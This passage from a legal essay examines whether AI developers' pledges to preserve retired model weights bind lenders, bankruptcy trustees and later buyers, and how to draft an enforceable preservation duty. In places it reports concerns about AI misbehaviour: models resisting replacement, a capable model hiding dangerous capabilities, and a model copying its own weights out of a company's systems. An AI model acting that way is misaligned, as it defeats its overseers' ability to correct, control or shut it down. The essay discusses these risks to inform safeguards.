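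A developer that waits until shortly before bankruptcy to keep a preservation promise may run into a separate rule on preferences. If an insolvent company performs an old obligation to one creditor within 90 days before its bankruptcy, and that creditor does better than it would have in a liquidation, the trustee can generally take the benefit back. If a developer had promised an archive a copy of its weights for years and sent it only in the last month before bankruptcy, the trustee might be able to recover the copy.

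### A lender's prior claim

A lender may already have rights over the weights before an archive gets involved. Technology companies often borrow against everything they own, including intangible property. Under Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, the lender obtains a security interest by agreement and makes it effective against most other parties by filing a short public notice. Trade secrets fall under what the Code calls "general intangibles."

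Lawyers still have some doubt about whether a lender's security interest can cover model weights. Baker Donelson warns lenders that weights may not fit standard descriptions of collateral, and Chafetz and colleagues ask whether a security interest can attach when ownership of an AI system is fragmented or uncertain. These doubts are weaker for a large developer that trained its own models and pledged all its general intangibles. An archive should assume that the lender's interest covers the weights.

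A lender that filed its notice before the archive acquired its right will normally rank ahead of the archive. If the developer defaults, the lender can sell the weights, and the sale ends rights that rank below the lender's. Giving the archive a copy may not solve the problem, because a security interest generally continues in property that the borrower transfers without the lender's permission. The loan agreement may also prohibit gifts, in which case donating the copy could put the developer in default.

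A secured lender has a strong position in bankruptcy. Section 363(k) normally lets it bid the debt it is owed in place of cash. In the earlier example, a lender owed $60 million and secured by all the weights could bid $45 million of that debt and beat both the $40 million and the $38 million offers. A trustee who expects no money to be left for other creditors may abandon the weights, and the lender can then take them. A bankrupt company may also borrow again to keep operating, and Chafetz and colleagues note that such loans are often secured by substantially all its assets. The court can rank the new lender ahead of existing secured lenders if it finds that the existing lenders have adequate protection.

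An archive therefore needs the lender's signature as well as the developer's. The lender should agree in writing that its security interest does not cover the sealed copy, and that anyone who buys the original weights from it takes on the duty to preserve them. Excluding the sealed copy hardly reduces the value of the lender's collateral, since nobody can run or release that copy. The duty on the buyer may reduce it more, and the developer will have the most bargaining power before it takes the loan. The developer will need the same agreement from every later lender.

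## Whether a public promise binds the next owner

An archive that has negotiated with a developer and its lender has a contract it can take to court. Everyone else who wants the weights kept has only the developer's public statement. That statement can bind a buyer only if it first binds the developer.

### A promise to nobody in particular

An ordinary contract needs a promise, a promisee who receives it, and consideration, which is something the promisee gives or does in exchange. Anthropic's announcement probably contains a promise, which in law is a statement that justifies the listener in thinking the speaker has made a commitment. Anthropic wrote that "we are committing to preserving the weights". But it later counted the pledge among its "preliminary steps", which sounds more like a policy still under development.

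The promisee is harder to identify. A company can make a contract with anyone who accepts a public offer. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), the English Court of Appeal made a manufacturer pay the £100 it had advertised to anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed. Mrs Carlill accepted the offer by using the smoke ball. Anthropic did not ask its readers to do anything in return for its promise, so they have no way to accept it.

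Paying customers pay Anthropic for access to current models. Those who subscribed before November 2025 cannot have been paying for the pledge, because it did not yet exist. A customer who subscribed later because of the pledge has a better argument, but would still have to overcome the terms of service. Such terms commonly make the written contract the whole agreement and let the company change its services.

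The pledge comes closest to a bargain with the models, because Anthropic hoped that in return they would be less inclined to resist replacement. But a model cannot be a party to a contract, and the exchange would be doubtful even between humans. An employee who promises not to blackmail the boss gives no consideration, because he already has a duty not to.

Under English law, a promise made in a deed binds the maker even if nobody gives consideration (something in return) for it. A deed is a formal document that the maker signs before a witness, and a developer could quickly execute one in favor of a named charity. Many American states, including California, have abolished the equivalent rule for sealed documents, so an American developer should take a real payment or service in return for its promise.

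### Whether anyone relied on it

American courts sometimes enforce a promise made without consideration because somebody acted on it, under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. The Delaware Supreme Court's test in *Lord v. Souder* (2000) requires the claimant to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant made a promise and reasonably expected it to induce action or forbearance, that the claimant reasonably relied on it to his detriment, and that only enforcement can avoid injustice.

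Suppose a historian spends $80,000 preparing a study of Claude Opus 3 that she means to finish in 2035, and Anthropic deletes the weights in 2030. She relied on the pledge, but perhaps not reasonably, because Anthropic promised to keep the files but never promised to let her run them. Even if she wins, the court may limit the remedy as justice requires, which could mean reimbursing the $80,000. A court can order the weights preserved only if she sues before the deletion, when she has lost very little.

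Secrecy makes reliance even harder to prove. An archive that trusts a film studio to look after a negative may decide not to make its own copy, and it is harmed if the studio destroys the film. Outsiders cannot copy secret weights, so the pledge seldom causes anyone to give up a chance to save them. An archive that broke off negotiations for a sealed copy because of the pledge would be an exception, and its correspondence could help prove that it relied on the pledge.

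Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, a charity can enforce a promised gift without proving that it relied on the promise, though many courts have not gone that far. In *King v. Trustees of Boston University* (1995), Coretta Scott King tried to recover papers that Martin Luther King Jr. had deposited with the university. He had written in 1964 that they would become the university's property when he died. The Massachusetts court declined to adopt the Restatement's rule but upheld a verdict for the university, partly because its staff had indexed the papers and looked after them more than a mere custodian would have to. A similar argument could be open to an archive that has received weights, or has at least built the storage for them, but not to a member of the public who only read a blog post.

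In England, relying on a promise generally gives a person a defense but not a right to sue, as the Court of Appeal held in *Combe v Combe* (1951). That rule is particularly unhelpful here because a developer can break a preservation pledge by deleting the weights without suing anyone, so there is no lawsuit in which to raise the defense.

### Who could bring the case

A model cannot sue to enforce a promise to preserve its weights, because no AI system has legal personhood, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) confirms. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems the basic private law rights that corporations already have. They expect this to make humans and AI systems less likely to fight, because each could rely on the other's promises.

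*Law at the Speed of AI* also describes law professor Shawn Bayern's argument that a limited liability company's operating agreement can give legal effect to an algorithm's decisions without new legislation. Under his approach, software could direct a company that has the usual power to sue. Both ideas are hard to apply to retired models, because a model in storage isn't running and so cannot notice a breach, instruct a lawyer or direct a company. Even with full legal rights, it would need a human representative or another AI system to act for it.

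Shareholders might be able to sue instead. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, Delaware law lets holders of at least 2 percent of its shares sue over the directors' duty to balance profit against the company's public purpose. If the shares trade on an exchange, the threshold is 2 percent or $2 million worth, whichever is less, so a moderately wealthy investor who wanted old models preserved could bring a case. The suit would probably fail, since directors have wide latitude in striking that balance.

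### Promising a human being instead

The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested a way around the model's lack of personhood when a developer promises to pay it. Nardo (2025) describes the scheme in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* and credits its core to a discussion with Weil. The developer wants a possibly misaligned model, whose goals may differ from those the developer intended, to work safely for a few years in return for later compensation. The model has reason to doubt that it would ever be paid.

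Under the scheme, the developer signs separate contracts with several people whom the model trusts. As consideration, each person agrees to recommend publicly that AI systems work for the developer. The developer agrees to pay that person if the model behaves as agreed and would spend the money acceptably. Each person also promises the model to spend the payment, or any court settlement if the developer refuses to pay, as the model asks. No court would enforce this promise to the model, so the model has to trust the people who make it. It does not have to trust the developer or expect a court to recognize an AI system's rights.

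Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, compares the arrangement to a British authorised unit trust, an investment fund in which a trustee holds assets for the investors. The comparison is too generous, because investors in a unit trust are legal persons who can sue a dishonest trustee, while the model can do nothing if an intermediary keeps the money.

Weil's scheme works better for preservation than for payment. An intermediary who is owed a duty to preserve weights doesn't have to hand over money or spend it on the model's instructions. It only has to check that the files exist and sue if the developer threatens to delete them. The second promise, which is unenforceable, then only requires the intermediary not to neglect this job or sell the developer a release. Separate contracts with several promisees guard against that, because the developer would have to buy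 a release from each of them.

A nonprofit is a better promisee than a person, who could die before a fifty-year promise ends. The nonprofit could provide consideration by paying a small annual fee or by storing the interview reports that Anthropic writes when it retires a model. Because a nonprofit would struggle to prove a financial loss, the contract should provide for a court order to preserve the model weights.

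One commenter on Nardo's post objected that a model would struggle to verify that such contracts exist, because the developer controls what it sees and could invent them. Nardo agreed and had no solution. The objection matters if preservation is meant to reassure the model, but not to a historian, who can ask the nonprofit for a copy of the contract. Another commenter, Stephen Fowler, worried that if prominent researchers felt obliged to an AI system, it would have a way to manipulate people. A duty to store files and never run them gives a model much less opportunity to do this than a duty to spend money on its behalf.

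A contract with a nonprofit is enforceable against the developer whatever anyone's character, but it gives the nonprofit no claim against the buyer in an asset sale, however honest the nonprofit is. Nardo came to think that most of the credibility would come from the character of the people involved and little from the legal mechanism. For preservation across a change of ownership, that view underestimates the contract's force against the developer and overlooks that neither the contract nor the nonprofit's honesty binds the buyer.

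### A developer can change its mind

Anthropic has already withdrawn one prominent promise, a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, which set out the precautions it would take as its models became more capable. Version 3.0, effective February 24, 2026, removed the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic did not need any outsider's consent because the pledge was in its own policy, which it could change.

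The preservation pledge has the same form as the promise to pause. Anthropic is less likely to drop it while the company remains independent, since a developer that pauses could lose its market position, while storing weights costs very little. The pledge is more vulnerable later, when a buyer wants exclusive possession of the weights or a shrinking company looks for activities to cut. Dropping it would also do more harm, because a company can readopt a promise to pause but cannot recover deleted weights.

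California law gives a rough idea of how a court might treat the withdrawal. Pacific Bell, a telephone company, had told its managers that it would find them other jobs if it eliminated theirs, so long as its business plan did not materially change, but it later ended the policy. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that an employer may end a policy of indefinite duration after a reasonable time, if it gives reasonable notice and does not take away benefits employees have already earned. Readers of Anthropic's website have a weaker claim than those managers, who had worked for years under the policy, although "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company" is arguably a more definite period than the one Pacific Bell set.

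Notice may be the most useful part of that decision. If a developer had to announce a withdrawal six months before deleting anything, an archive would have time to offer to take the files. Anthropic's pledge includes no notice period.

### The thousand-dollar promise

The best American example of a later owner being held to a public promise comes from computer networking. In 1994, National Semiconductor wanted the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which sets technical standards, to adopt its method for letting network devices agree on a connection speed. It wrote to the IEEE promising to license the technology to anyone implementing the standard for a single payment of $1,000. The IEEE adopted the method, which became part of the dominant form of Ethernet.

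The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* traces what happened to the patents. National assigned them in 1998 to Vertical Networks, a company founded by former National employees. National had first given Vertical a copy of the letter, and the contract acknowledged that standards commitments might encumber some of the patents. In 2002 Vertical told the IEEE that new terms superseded the promise, then demanded much larger royalties and sued several manufacturers. In late 2003 it transferred the patents to Negotiated Data Solutions (N-Data), a company owned by the lawyer who had handled them for Vertical. N-Data also knew about the letter but refused requests for the $1,000 license.

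In January 2008, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a complaint against N-Data and a settlement. The FTC relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair methods of competition and unfair acts or practices, and did not argue that a contract bound N-Data. It alleged that N-Data had competed unfairly by coercing manufacturers who could no longer abandon the technology. It also alleged an unfair act or practice, which required substantial injury to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed. The FTC counted manufacturers as consumers and predicted millions of dollars in excess payments.

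Under the order, N-Data could not enforce the patents without first offering the $1,000 license. If a manufacturer ignored the offer for 120 days, N-Data could sue, but had to make a second offer at $35,000 when it sued. N-Data could transfer the patents only to a single buyer that agreed to be bound by the order, whereas National's letter had failed to bind the buyers in earlier sales.

The commissioners split three to two. In the *Dissenting Statement of Chairman Majoras*, Deborah Platt Majoras argued that National had deceived nobody in 1994 and that the IEEE had not objected when Vertical changed the terms. The IEEE had asked for some edits and posted the new letter on its website. Any company could have made a binding agreement with National, but none had tried to accept the $1,000 offer until after the new letter was posted. She also thought that using consumer protection powers to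 protect large computer manufacturers was unjustifiable, and she saw no principle that would stop the majority's theory from applying to ordinary breaches of contract.

The FTC majority tried to set limits, writing that "merely breaching a prior commitment is not enough" and that the standard-setting context and the lock-in were critical. The case also settled, so no court tested either theory. The FTC noted in its announcement that its complaint was not a finding that N-Data had broken the law, and N-Data did not admit that it had.

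A buyer of Anthropic could not plausibly claim ignorance of a preservation pledge that has been on the company's website since 2025, and in that respect the pledge resembles National's letter. The two have little else in common. National got its technology into the standard because of its promise, and an industry then built millions of devices around that technology, whereas deleting an old model doesn't raise anyone's prices. Majoras's point about people who could have obtained a binding agreement and didn't would also count against anyone who knew of the public pledges for years without asking for a contract.

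The majority relied on an earlier case that is slightly more similar to a preservation pledge. Orkin, a pest control company, had promised customers lifetime service for a fixed annual fee and then raised the fee. The FTC found this unfair, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1988. Orkin's promise, like Anthropic's, had no fixed end date, but more than 200,000 customers had signed written contracts and were paying under them. Even if a preservation pledge met the test, only the FTC could act, because private parties cannot sue under Section 5.

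### Nortel's patents

Licensing promises became an issue again in June 2011, when the Canadian telecommunications company Nortel, which had filed for bankruptcy in 2009, auctioned about 6,000 patents. Google opened the bidding at $900 million. A consortium that included Apple, Microsoft, Ericsson and Sony won with a bid of $4.5 billion, and courts in Delaware and Ontario approved the sale in July.

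A free and clear sale put at risk both ordinary licenses and Nortel's assurances to standards bodies that it would license certain patents on reasonable terms. Before the auction, Microsoft objected that Google's proposed terms would end its license under a 2006 agreement with Nortel. The IEEE appears to have asked for the assurances it had received to survive the sale. How far they survived depends on the exact wording of the sale order and on the exceptions in the purchase agreement, and a lawyer should check both on the court's docket before citing Nortel. It is not safe to treat the case as a ruling that public promises survive a bankruptcy sale.

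The evidence of pressure from outside the bankruptcy is firmer. The new owners, including Apple and Microsoft, had to satisfy the Justice Department, which reviewed the purchase on antitrust grounds. When the department closed its review in February 2012, it said that Apple's and Microsoft's own public commitments to license patents essential to standards on fair terms had lessened its concerns.

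Supporters of a preservation pledge could object before the sale, as Microsoft did, but they might not have the same leverage. Microsoft held a license, and the IEEE spoke for an industry that used the technology. An antitrust agency would have little reason to care whether the buyer of a bankrupt AI developer kept its obsolete models.

### Reliance by a whole market

The law professor Jorge Contreras has tried to give promises like National's a firmer legal basis in *A Market Reliance Theory for FRAND Commitments and Other Patent Pledges* (2015). (A FRAND commitment is a promise to license patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.) He starts from promissory estoppel but drops its requirement that whoever enforces a promise prove they relied on it directly. That requirement is awkward because a small manufacturer may never have read a patent owner's letter to a standards body.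 It builds to the standard because other companies do, and they do so partly because of the letter.

Contreras borrows his solution from securities law. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court let investors sue over misleading public statements without proving that they had read them. Because the market price reflected public information, a court could presume that anyone who traded at that price had relied on the statements. Contreras would likewise presume that firms in a market relied on a public patent pledge, unless the patent owner proves otherwise.

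His theory would help with a preservation pledge only if a market depended on the pledge. Companies do not design products on the assumption that Claude Opus 3 will still be in storage in 2040, so Anthropic could easily rebut the presumption. This could change if universities built research programs around stored models, or if courts began to expect developers to produce old models as evidence. People would then be spending money because the weights existed.

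Evidence that a market relied on a promise also doesn't establish that a buyer must keep it. Patent law helps here because a buyer of a patent takes it subject to existing licenses, and someone enforcing a licensing pledge can argue that the same rule should apply. A patent owner also has to go to court to collect royalties, and the manufacturer can then raise the pledge as a defense. Even so, the IEEE's later rules require a company that gives a licensing assurance to pass the obligation on to anyone who buys the patents. Trade secret law has no settled rule about preservation that could support a similar argument, and the owner of a file can delete it without anyone's help.

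### Privacy promises in bankruptcy

Toysmart, an online toy store majority-owned by Disney, told customers it would never share their personal information with a third party. It closed in May 2000 and offered its customer list for sale. The FTC sued in July, alleging that a sale would make the promise deceptive. Under a settlement reached soon after, Toysmart could sell the list only with the whole website, and only to a buyer in a related business that agreed to take over the privacy policy. Commissioner Orson Swindle dissented because he thought a promise never to share information ruled out any sale. Many state attorneys general also objected, and the bankruptcy judge declined to approve the conditions before a buyer had appeared.

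No suitable buyer appeared, and in early 2001 a Disney subsidiary paid $50,000 for Toysmart to destroy its customer list. Everyone who wanted the privacy promise kept could accept this, because destroying the data harmed nobody's privacy, but destroying model weights would completely defeat a pledge to preserve them.

The FTC had a case against Toysmart because customers had given the company their names, addresses and children's birthdays in exchange for its promise to keep them private. Anthropic's customers don't give the company anything in exchange for its preservation pledge. A deception claim would be stronger if a developer used preservation to win subscribers, for instance by telling people attached to a particular model that it would always exist.

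Congress responded to Toysmart in 2005 by adding a rule on personal information to the Bankruptcy Code. *Data Sales Under Section 363* (Campbell, 2026) explains that the rule applies if a bankrupt company had told customers it would not transfer their personally identifiable information to unaffiliated third parties, and that policy was in effect when the case began. The trustee can then sell the information in a way that is consistent with the policy. For any other sale, the court must have a consumer privacy ombudsman appointed, and can approve the sale only if it would not violate other law.

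The ombudsman is a disinterested person who advises the judge but cannot veto a sale. The ombudsman may report on what the policy promised, how the sale could affect customers' privacy, the sale's costs and benefits, and less harmful alternatives. Campbell tells trustees not to see the appointment as an obstacle, since an independent report can make approval easier.

Model weights themselves fall outside this rule because they are not personally identifiable information. The Code's definition of that term covers details, such as names, addresses and card numbers, that individuals gave the company when obtaining a product or service for personal use. The rule also applies only to policies against transferring information, and a preservation pledge does not forbid a transfer. Selling the weights is consistent with the pledge until the buyer deletes them.

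A lawyer might argue that the court should appoint an ombudsman after all, because a model trained on customers' conversations has memorized some of their personal information. This argument is risky for an archive, since an ombudsman who found personal information in old weights might well recommend erasing them. Privacy regulators often regard deletion as the remedy. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete users' photos and videos that it had wrongly kept, along with the models it had developed with them.

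The most prominent test of the 2005 rule was the bankruptcy of 23andMe, which sold genetic tests. The company filed in Missouri in March 2025, when it held the genetic data of about 15 million people. The pharmaceutical company Regeneron won an auction in May with a bid of $256 million, but the bidding reopened and TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, won with $305 million. More than two dozen states sued to stop any sale of the data without customers' express consent, and the ombudsman, the law professor Neil Richards, recommended seeking that consent. The judge approved the sale to TTAM in June without requiring fresh consent from every customer. TTAM agreed to honor the existing privacy policies, including customers' right to delete their data, and to add some protections.

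The wording of 23andMe's privacy statement made this outcome much easier to reach. The company told customers that their information might pass to a new owner in a sale or bankruptcy, and that the statement would still apply to it. A trustee in a case about weights would have no ombudsman and no large group of attorneys general. But a judge reviewing a sale, or a buyer hoping to avoid a public fight, could still adopt a promise that the developer had written to cover later owners of the weights. Anthropic's pledge has no term about later owners.

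## Writing a preservation duty that a stranger could carry out

A term meant to bind later owners is useful only if they can tell from it what to do. The person who has to carry it out in 2050 may work for a liquidator or a hardware company and have nobody to ask what the developer meant. Covenants, easements, trusts and deposits all need clear instructions, so the drafter should settle those before choosing which of these forms to use.

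### Which models and which files

Anthropic's pledge covers released models and those in "significant internal use", but an outsider could not work out years later which internal models qualified. Even a product name can be too vague. GPT-4o went through several versions, which is why campaigners asked for the March 2025 version. A developer may also hold the base model from before assistant training, snapshots saved during training, and compressed versions that are cheaper to run. The duty should cover a list of exact versions, starting with those that customers used. The developer should add each model to the list at release, because a company in trouble may stop updating it.

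To run a model again, the holder needs the weights, architecture, tokenizer and inference code, the exact versions of the software libraries that the code calls, and the template that marks where a user's turn ends and the model's begins. Without the template, a model can behave oddly. A commenter on Mowshowitz's essay proposed restarting old models from time to time, and another pointed out that installing everything they depend on may not be easy. Developers also tune their code for particular chips, which may be impossible to buy in thirty years. A simple, slow version of the code that runs on ordinary processors would guard against that. A set of test prompts with the model's original answers would let a later engineer check whether the restart worked.

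The duty should cover the files rather than the drives that hold them. In *Model weight preservation*, the philosopher Bradford Saad questions whether files are the right thing to save if the aim is for the model itself to survive. He compares weights to DNA, since storing a person's DNA would not keep that person alive. He tentatively suggests also keeping the hardware on which a model's weights were first stored, in case that matters morally. A developer could do this as an extra, but a duty tied to one drive could no longer be met once that drive failed, and moving the files to a better drive would breach it.

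### Copies, time and money

If three copies each have a 1 percent chance of being lost in a given year, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three that year is one in a million. The risk is much higher if all three are in one cloud account, because the provider can delete them all over a single unpaid bill. The duty should therefore specify how many copies to keep and require that different operators hold them. Each extra copy is also another target for thieves, so two or three well-guarded copies are better than ten.

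A fixed term, such as fifty years from a stated date, avoids arguments about when a company's lifetime ends. When the term ends, the holder should have to offer the files to someone else before deleting them.

The drafter then has to choose between banning deletion and requiring the holder to pay for upkeep. A ban is simple and costs the holder little, but the holder can still lose the files by leaving a storage bill unpaid or letting a drive decay. A duty of upkeep covers both cases, but a holder without money can't perform it, and property law binds later owners to bans more readily than to duties to spend money.

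Courts also hesitate to enforce duties that need long supervision. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1997), the House of Lords refused to order a supermarket to keep trading. Lord Hoffmann distinguished an order to carry on an activity from an order to achieve a result, which a court can check more easily. "Keep three readable copies of these files" is closer to a result than "maintain an archive to professional standards". The best arrangement combines a ban on deletion with a specific duty to maintain the copies and a separate fund to pay for the maintenance.

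Fine-tuning, which means training a model further, changes its weights, and merging combines them with another model's. Neither harms preservation if the holder works on a separate copy. Overwriting the preserved copy should count as a breach even if the result is a better model, because the holder can still make a modified version from the original but may be unable to recover the original from a modified version. Some people might prefer a looser rule on welfare grounds, because instances of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reported preferring modification to exact preservation when Saad asked them. He does not treat such answers as settling the matter.

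### When a model is too dangerous to keep

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, argues that Anthropic should not have made its pledge. He imagines people discovering that a model already in use for some time is extremely capable at building biological weapons, attacking computer systems or improving itself. He finds this plausible because tests before release miss capabilities, and a capable model might hide them. The company would then need to shut the model down quickly. If it kept the weights, an outsider might steal them, or the model itself or a related one might copy them out of the company's systems. He concludes that Anthropic should break its promise if the case is severe enough.

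Saad finds the concern "fairly compelling". He considers the reply that an absolute promise would help humans make deals with misaligned AI systems, but he doubts that anyone would believe such a promise. A commitment with safety exceptions would be more credible. This seems right, because everybody can predict that a responsible developer would delete a model to prevent a catastrophe, and denying this casts doubt on the rest of the pledge. Häggström's objection therefore rules out an absolute promise but not one with a suitable exception.

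The exception for dangerous models must be narrow, because a buyer that wants to save money or avoid lawsuits could otherwise delete its old models by claiming they are dangerous. One of Häggström's readers suggested keeping such a model offline in a maximum-security facility, where researchers could study it for a period, perhaps with a set date for permanent deletion. Offline storage greatly reduces the risk of theft over a network, though an employee could still steal a drive. The clause should require the holder to try isolating the model first and allow deletion only if isolation is not enough.

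The duty should also require whoever decides whether to delete the weights to assess how much danger the model adds at that time. A model considered dangerous in 2026 may add no danger beyond that of the models anyone can download in 2036. If thieves already have the weights, deleting the preserved copy mainly prevents defenders from studying the model.

### Orders to delete a model

Anthropic's constitution gives one example of an extreme case, a legal duty to delete. Regulators have imposed such duties. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the American practice to the FTC's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, which had to delete any algorithms that came "in whole or in part" from data improperly collected from Facebook users.

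The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, its settlement with the photo app maker Everalbum, gave the company ninety days to destroy any model developed even partly with users' face data and to confirm this under penalty of perjury. The order defined the company to include its "successors and assigns", and it required notice within fourteen days of a bankruptcy filing or a relevant merger or sale. A duty to delete models under an order like this follows the business to a new owner much more reliably than a public pledge to keep them does.

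Everalbum could retain a model if a law, a court order or an "other legal obligation" required it, for example to safeguard evidence in a lawsuit. An archive might argue that a preservation contract is such an obligation. The FTC would probably answer that the phrase means duties imposed by public authority. That is the stronger argument, because otherwise any company could avoid deletion by signing a contract with a friendly party.

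Copies held elsewhere may not be safe either. The FTC required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete algorithms built on images from its facial recognition system and to direct third parties to delete them too. An archive holding a copy of an affected model could expect the same instruction. Bankruptcy does not stop a regulator from seeking deletion. Rite Aid was bankrupt at the time, and the FTC's *Stipulated Order* (2023) required it to seek the bankruptcy court's approval for the settlement.

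A company may also delete a model under pressure without being ordered to. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about three million user photos to Clarifai, which trained facial recognition models on them. The FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026. Clarifai then deleted the photos and the models, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) adds that Clarifai certified the deletion to the FTC on April 7, though nobody had accused it of wrongdoing. An exception limited to deletions that the law requires might not have covered Clarifai, so a drafter should decide whether to include such cases.

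Copyright could have a wider reach, because large models learn from so many protected works. *Deletion is not infringement* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) quotes the American statute that lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies and of "masters" and other articles used to reproduce them. Whether a model is such an article remains open. In the *Bartz v. Anthropic* settlement, Anthropic agreed to destroy its files of pirated books, a much smaller loss than destroying the models trained on them.

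On July 31, 2026, a Munich court decided a case that the music rights society GEMA brought against the song generator Suno. It held that the model itself infringes and that memorized works in models on German servers are unlawful reproductions, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026). PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the court ordered Suno to stop storing six works as parameters inside the model. The order does not expressly require Suno to delete the model, but Suno may find it hard to obey while keeping the model unchanged in Germany. The judgment is not final. If it stands, even a sealed copy on a German server could infringe, since storage alone would be enough.

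The English High Court took a different view of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Adde (2026) reports in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the court rejected a claim that importing and distributing the model was secondary copyright infringement. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal, calling the point novel and important. A drafter should consider this disagreement when choosing where to keep copies.

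A developer facing an order might offer to remove the offending material and keep the rest of the model, but regulators have reason to be wary. Siddiqui and five co-authors (2025) tested methods of making image classifiers forget particular training examples. After the removal, accuracy on those examples fell to around 50 percent, but further training on only the remaining data brought it back to nearly 100 percent. A model retrained from scratch without the examples stayed at 50 percent. Newer methods may do better. The University of Maryland's *UMD Team Develops Precise ‘Undo Button’ for AI Memory* presents one as an alternative to discarding a model and training again at a cost of millions. But removal alters the weights, so the clause should allow it only where the alternative is losing the whole model.

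The holder should also have to contest a deletion order, or at least ask for time. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reports that FTC commissioner Mark Meador said in March 2026 that people view deletion of data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures", though he left all options open. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* reports that the agency withdrew a 2024 order against a maker of AI writing software. If that order had required the company to destroy a model, the withdrawal would have come too late to save it.

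### Who decides that an exception applies

When a court or regulator orders the weights deleted, nobody else has to decide whether deletion is justified. When the reason for deletion is safety, someone else has to make that decision, and every candidate has a drawback.

| Who decides | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The holder | Can act within hours | May save money by finding a danger |
| The archive that enforces the duty | Gains nothing from deletion | Exists to keep models, so may underrate a danger |
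| A government agency | May have secret information about threats | A private contract cannot oblige it to answer |
| A court | Hears both sides and can bind them | Is slow and depends on expert witnesses |
| A panel named in the contract | Can combine security and preservation expertise | Needs pay, access and new members for decades |

The holder should be free to take a model offline immediately, on its own judgment, because it can reverse that step. Deleting the model should require a written finding from the panel, with a short deadline and a right for either side to go to court. If the panel no longer exists, a court or a named professional body should appoint a new one, so that a buyer cannot gain the panel's power by letting it lapse.

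### Why outsiders must be able to check

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the sixteen eventual signatories on how far their own public documents showed they had kept these commitments. They split the commitments into thirty yes-or-no indicators and counted evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent.

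Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The abstract gives the average score for that commitment as 17 percent, while the results section gives 22.9 percent. Only the lower figure is possible, because the other five companies scored at most 66.7 percent, so the average across all sixteen cannot exceed 21 percent.

A zero meant that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence, so a company may have kept its promise in private. The scores therefore can't show how many promises the companies broke, which is the best argument for a duty that outsiders can check. Two of the researchers scored every indicator independently and disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 scores, largely because the commitments were ambiguous. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that they have been fulfilled.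 A drafter can run a simple version of this test by giving the clause to two strangers and asking each whether an imaginary holder of the weights has complied.

### Proving that a file still exists

A 2026 proposal would have developers prove regularly that they still hold their retired weights, without sending the files to anybody. It relies on proofs of retrievability, which the cryptographers Ari Juels and Burton Kaliski introduced in 2007. One simple version works like this:

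1. The developer adds some redundant data to the files, so that an engineer could rebuild them even if 1 percent went missing, and cuts the result into small blocks.
2. It calculates a hash of each block, a short number that changes if a single bit of the block changes. It then hashes these numbers in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one number remains. This is the fingerprint, which it enters in a dated public register.
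3. Each month, a public source of random numbers selects a few hundred blocks. The holder cannot know beforehand which ones.
4. The holder produces those blocks and the neighboring hashes that connect them to the fingerprint.
5. Anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the answer with the register.

The fingerprint alone would not prove later that the holder still has the weights, because the holder could write it down and delete the files. Checking randomly chosen blocks of the weights would expose this. Two terabytes of weights make about 500 million blocks of four kilobytes. If the holder has lost 1 percent of them, a check of 460 random blocks will find at least one missing block 99 percent of the time. A smaller loss may escape the check, but the redundant data can repair it.

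This version reveals the selected blocks, about a millionth of the model each month. The proofs in the proposal are supposed to reveal nothing about the contents, which requires more complex mathematics to combine and disguise the blocks.

Even a perfect record of proofs doesn't show that the registered file is the model customers used. A developer could register a file full of zeros and keep it intact for fifty years. An auditor therefore has to run the file at the start and compare its answers with those of the live service. The developer could also register the file's fingerprint on the day it releases the model, before it has much reason to cheat.

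Another check is to look for traces of training in the stored file. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) describes a test by Kuditipudi, Huang, Zhu and colleagues of whether one language model derives from another. It measures whether the order of the first model's training data correlates with the probabilities the second model assigns to that data. An auditor who knew part of that order could run the test on a stored file. But the test also works on fine-tuned or merged models, so a positive result shows that the file derives from the original model, not that it is the exact version customers used.

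A holder can also use one file to pass the checks for three copies, unless it encrypts each copy differently and registers a separate fingerprint for each. It can still prove possession of an encrypted file after losing the key, and it can delete a file after proving possession. The proposal calls its method safer than escrow because it creates no new copies, but this also means that a failed proof may mean the only copy is gone. If other copies exist, their holders will know to make a replacement. An archive may also learn from a failed proof that a developer is in financial trouble while there is still time to appear in the bankruptcy.

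### What the duty would cost

The same proposal estimates that storing a multi-terabyte model costs a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over thirty years with redundancy. The proposal describes this as well under 0.1 percent of the cost of training, which is true if training cost well over $10 million.

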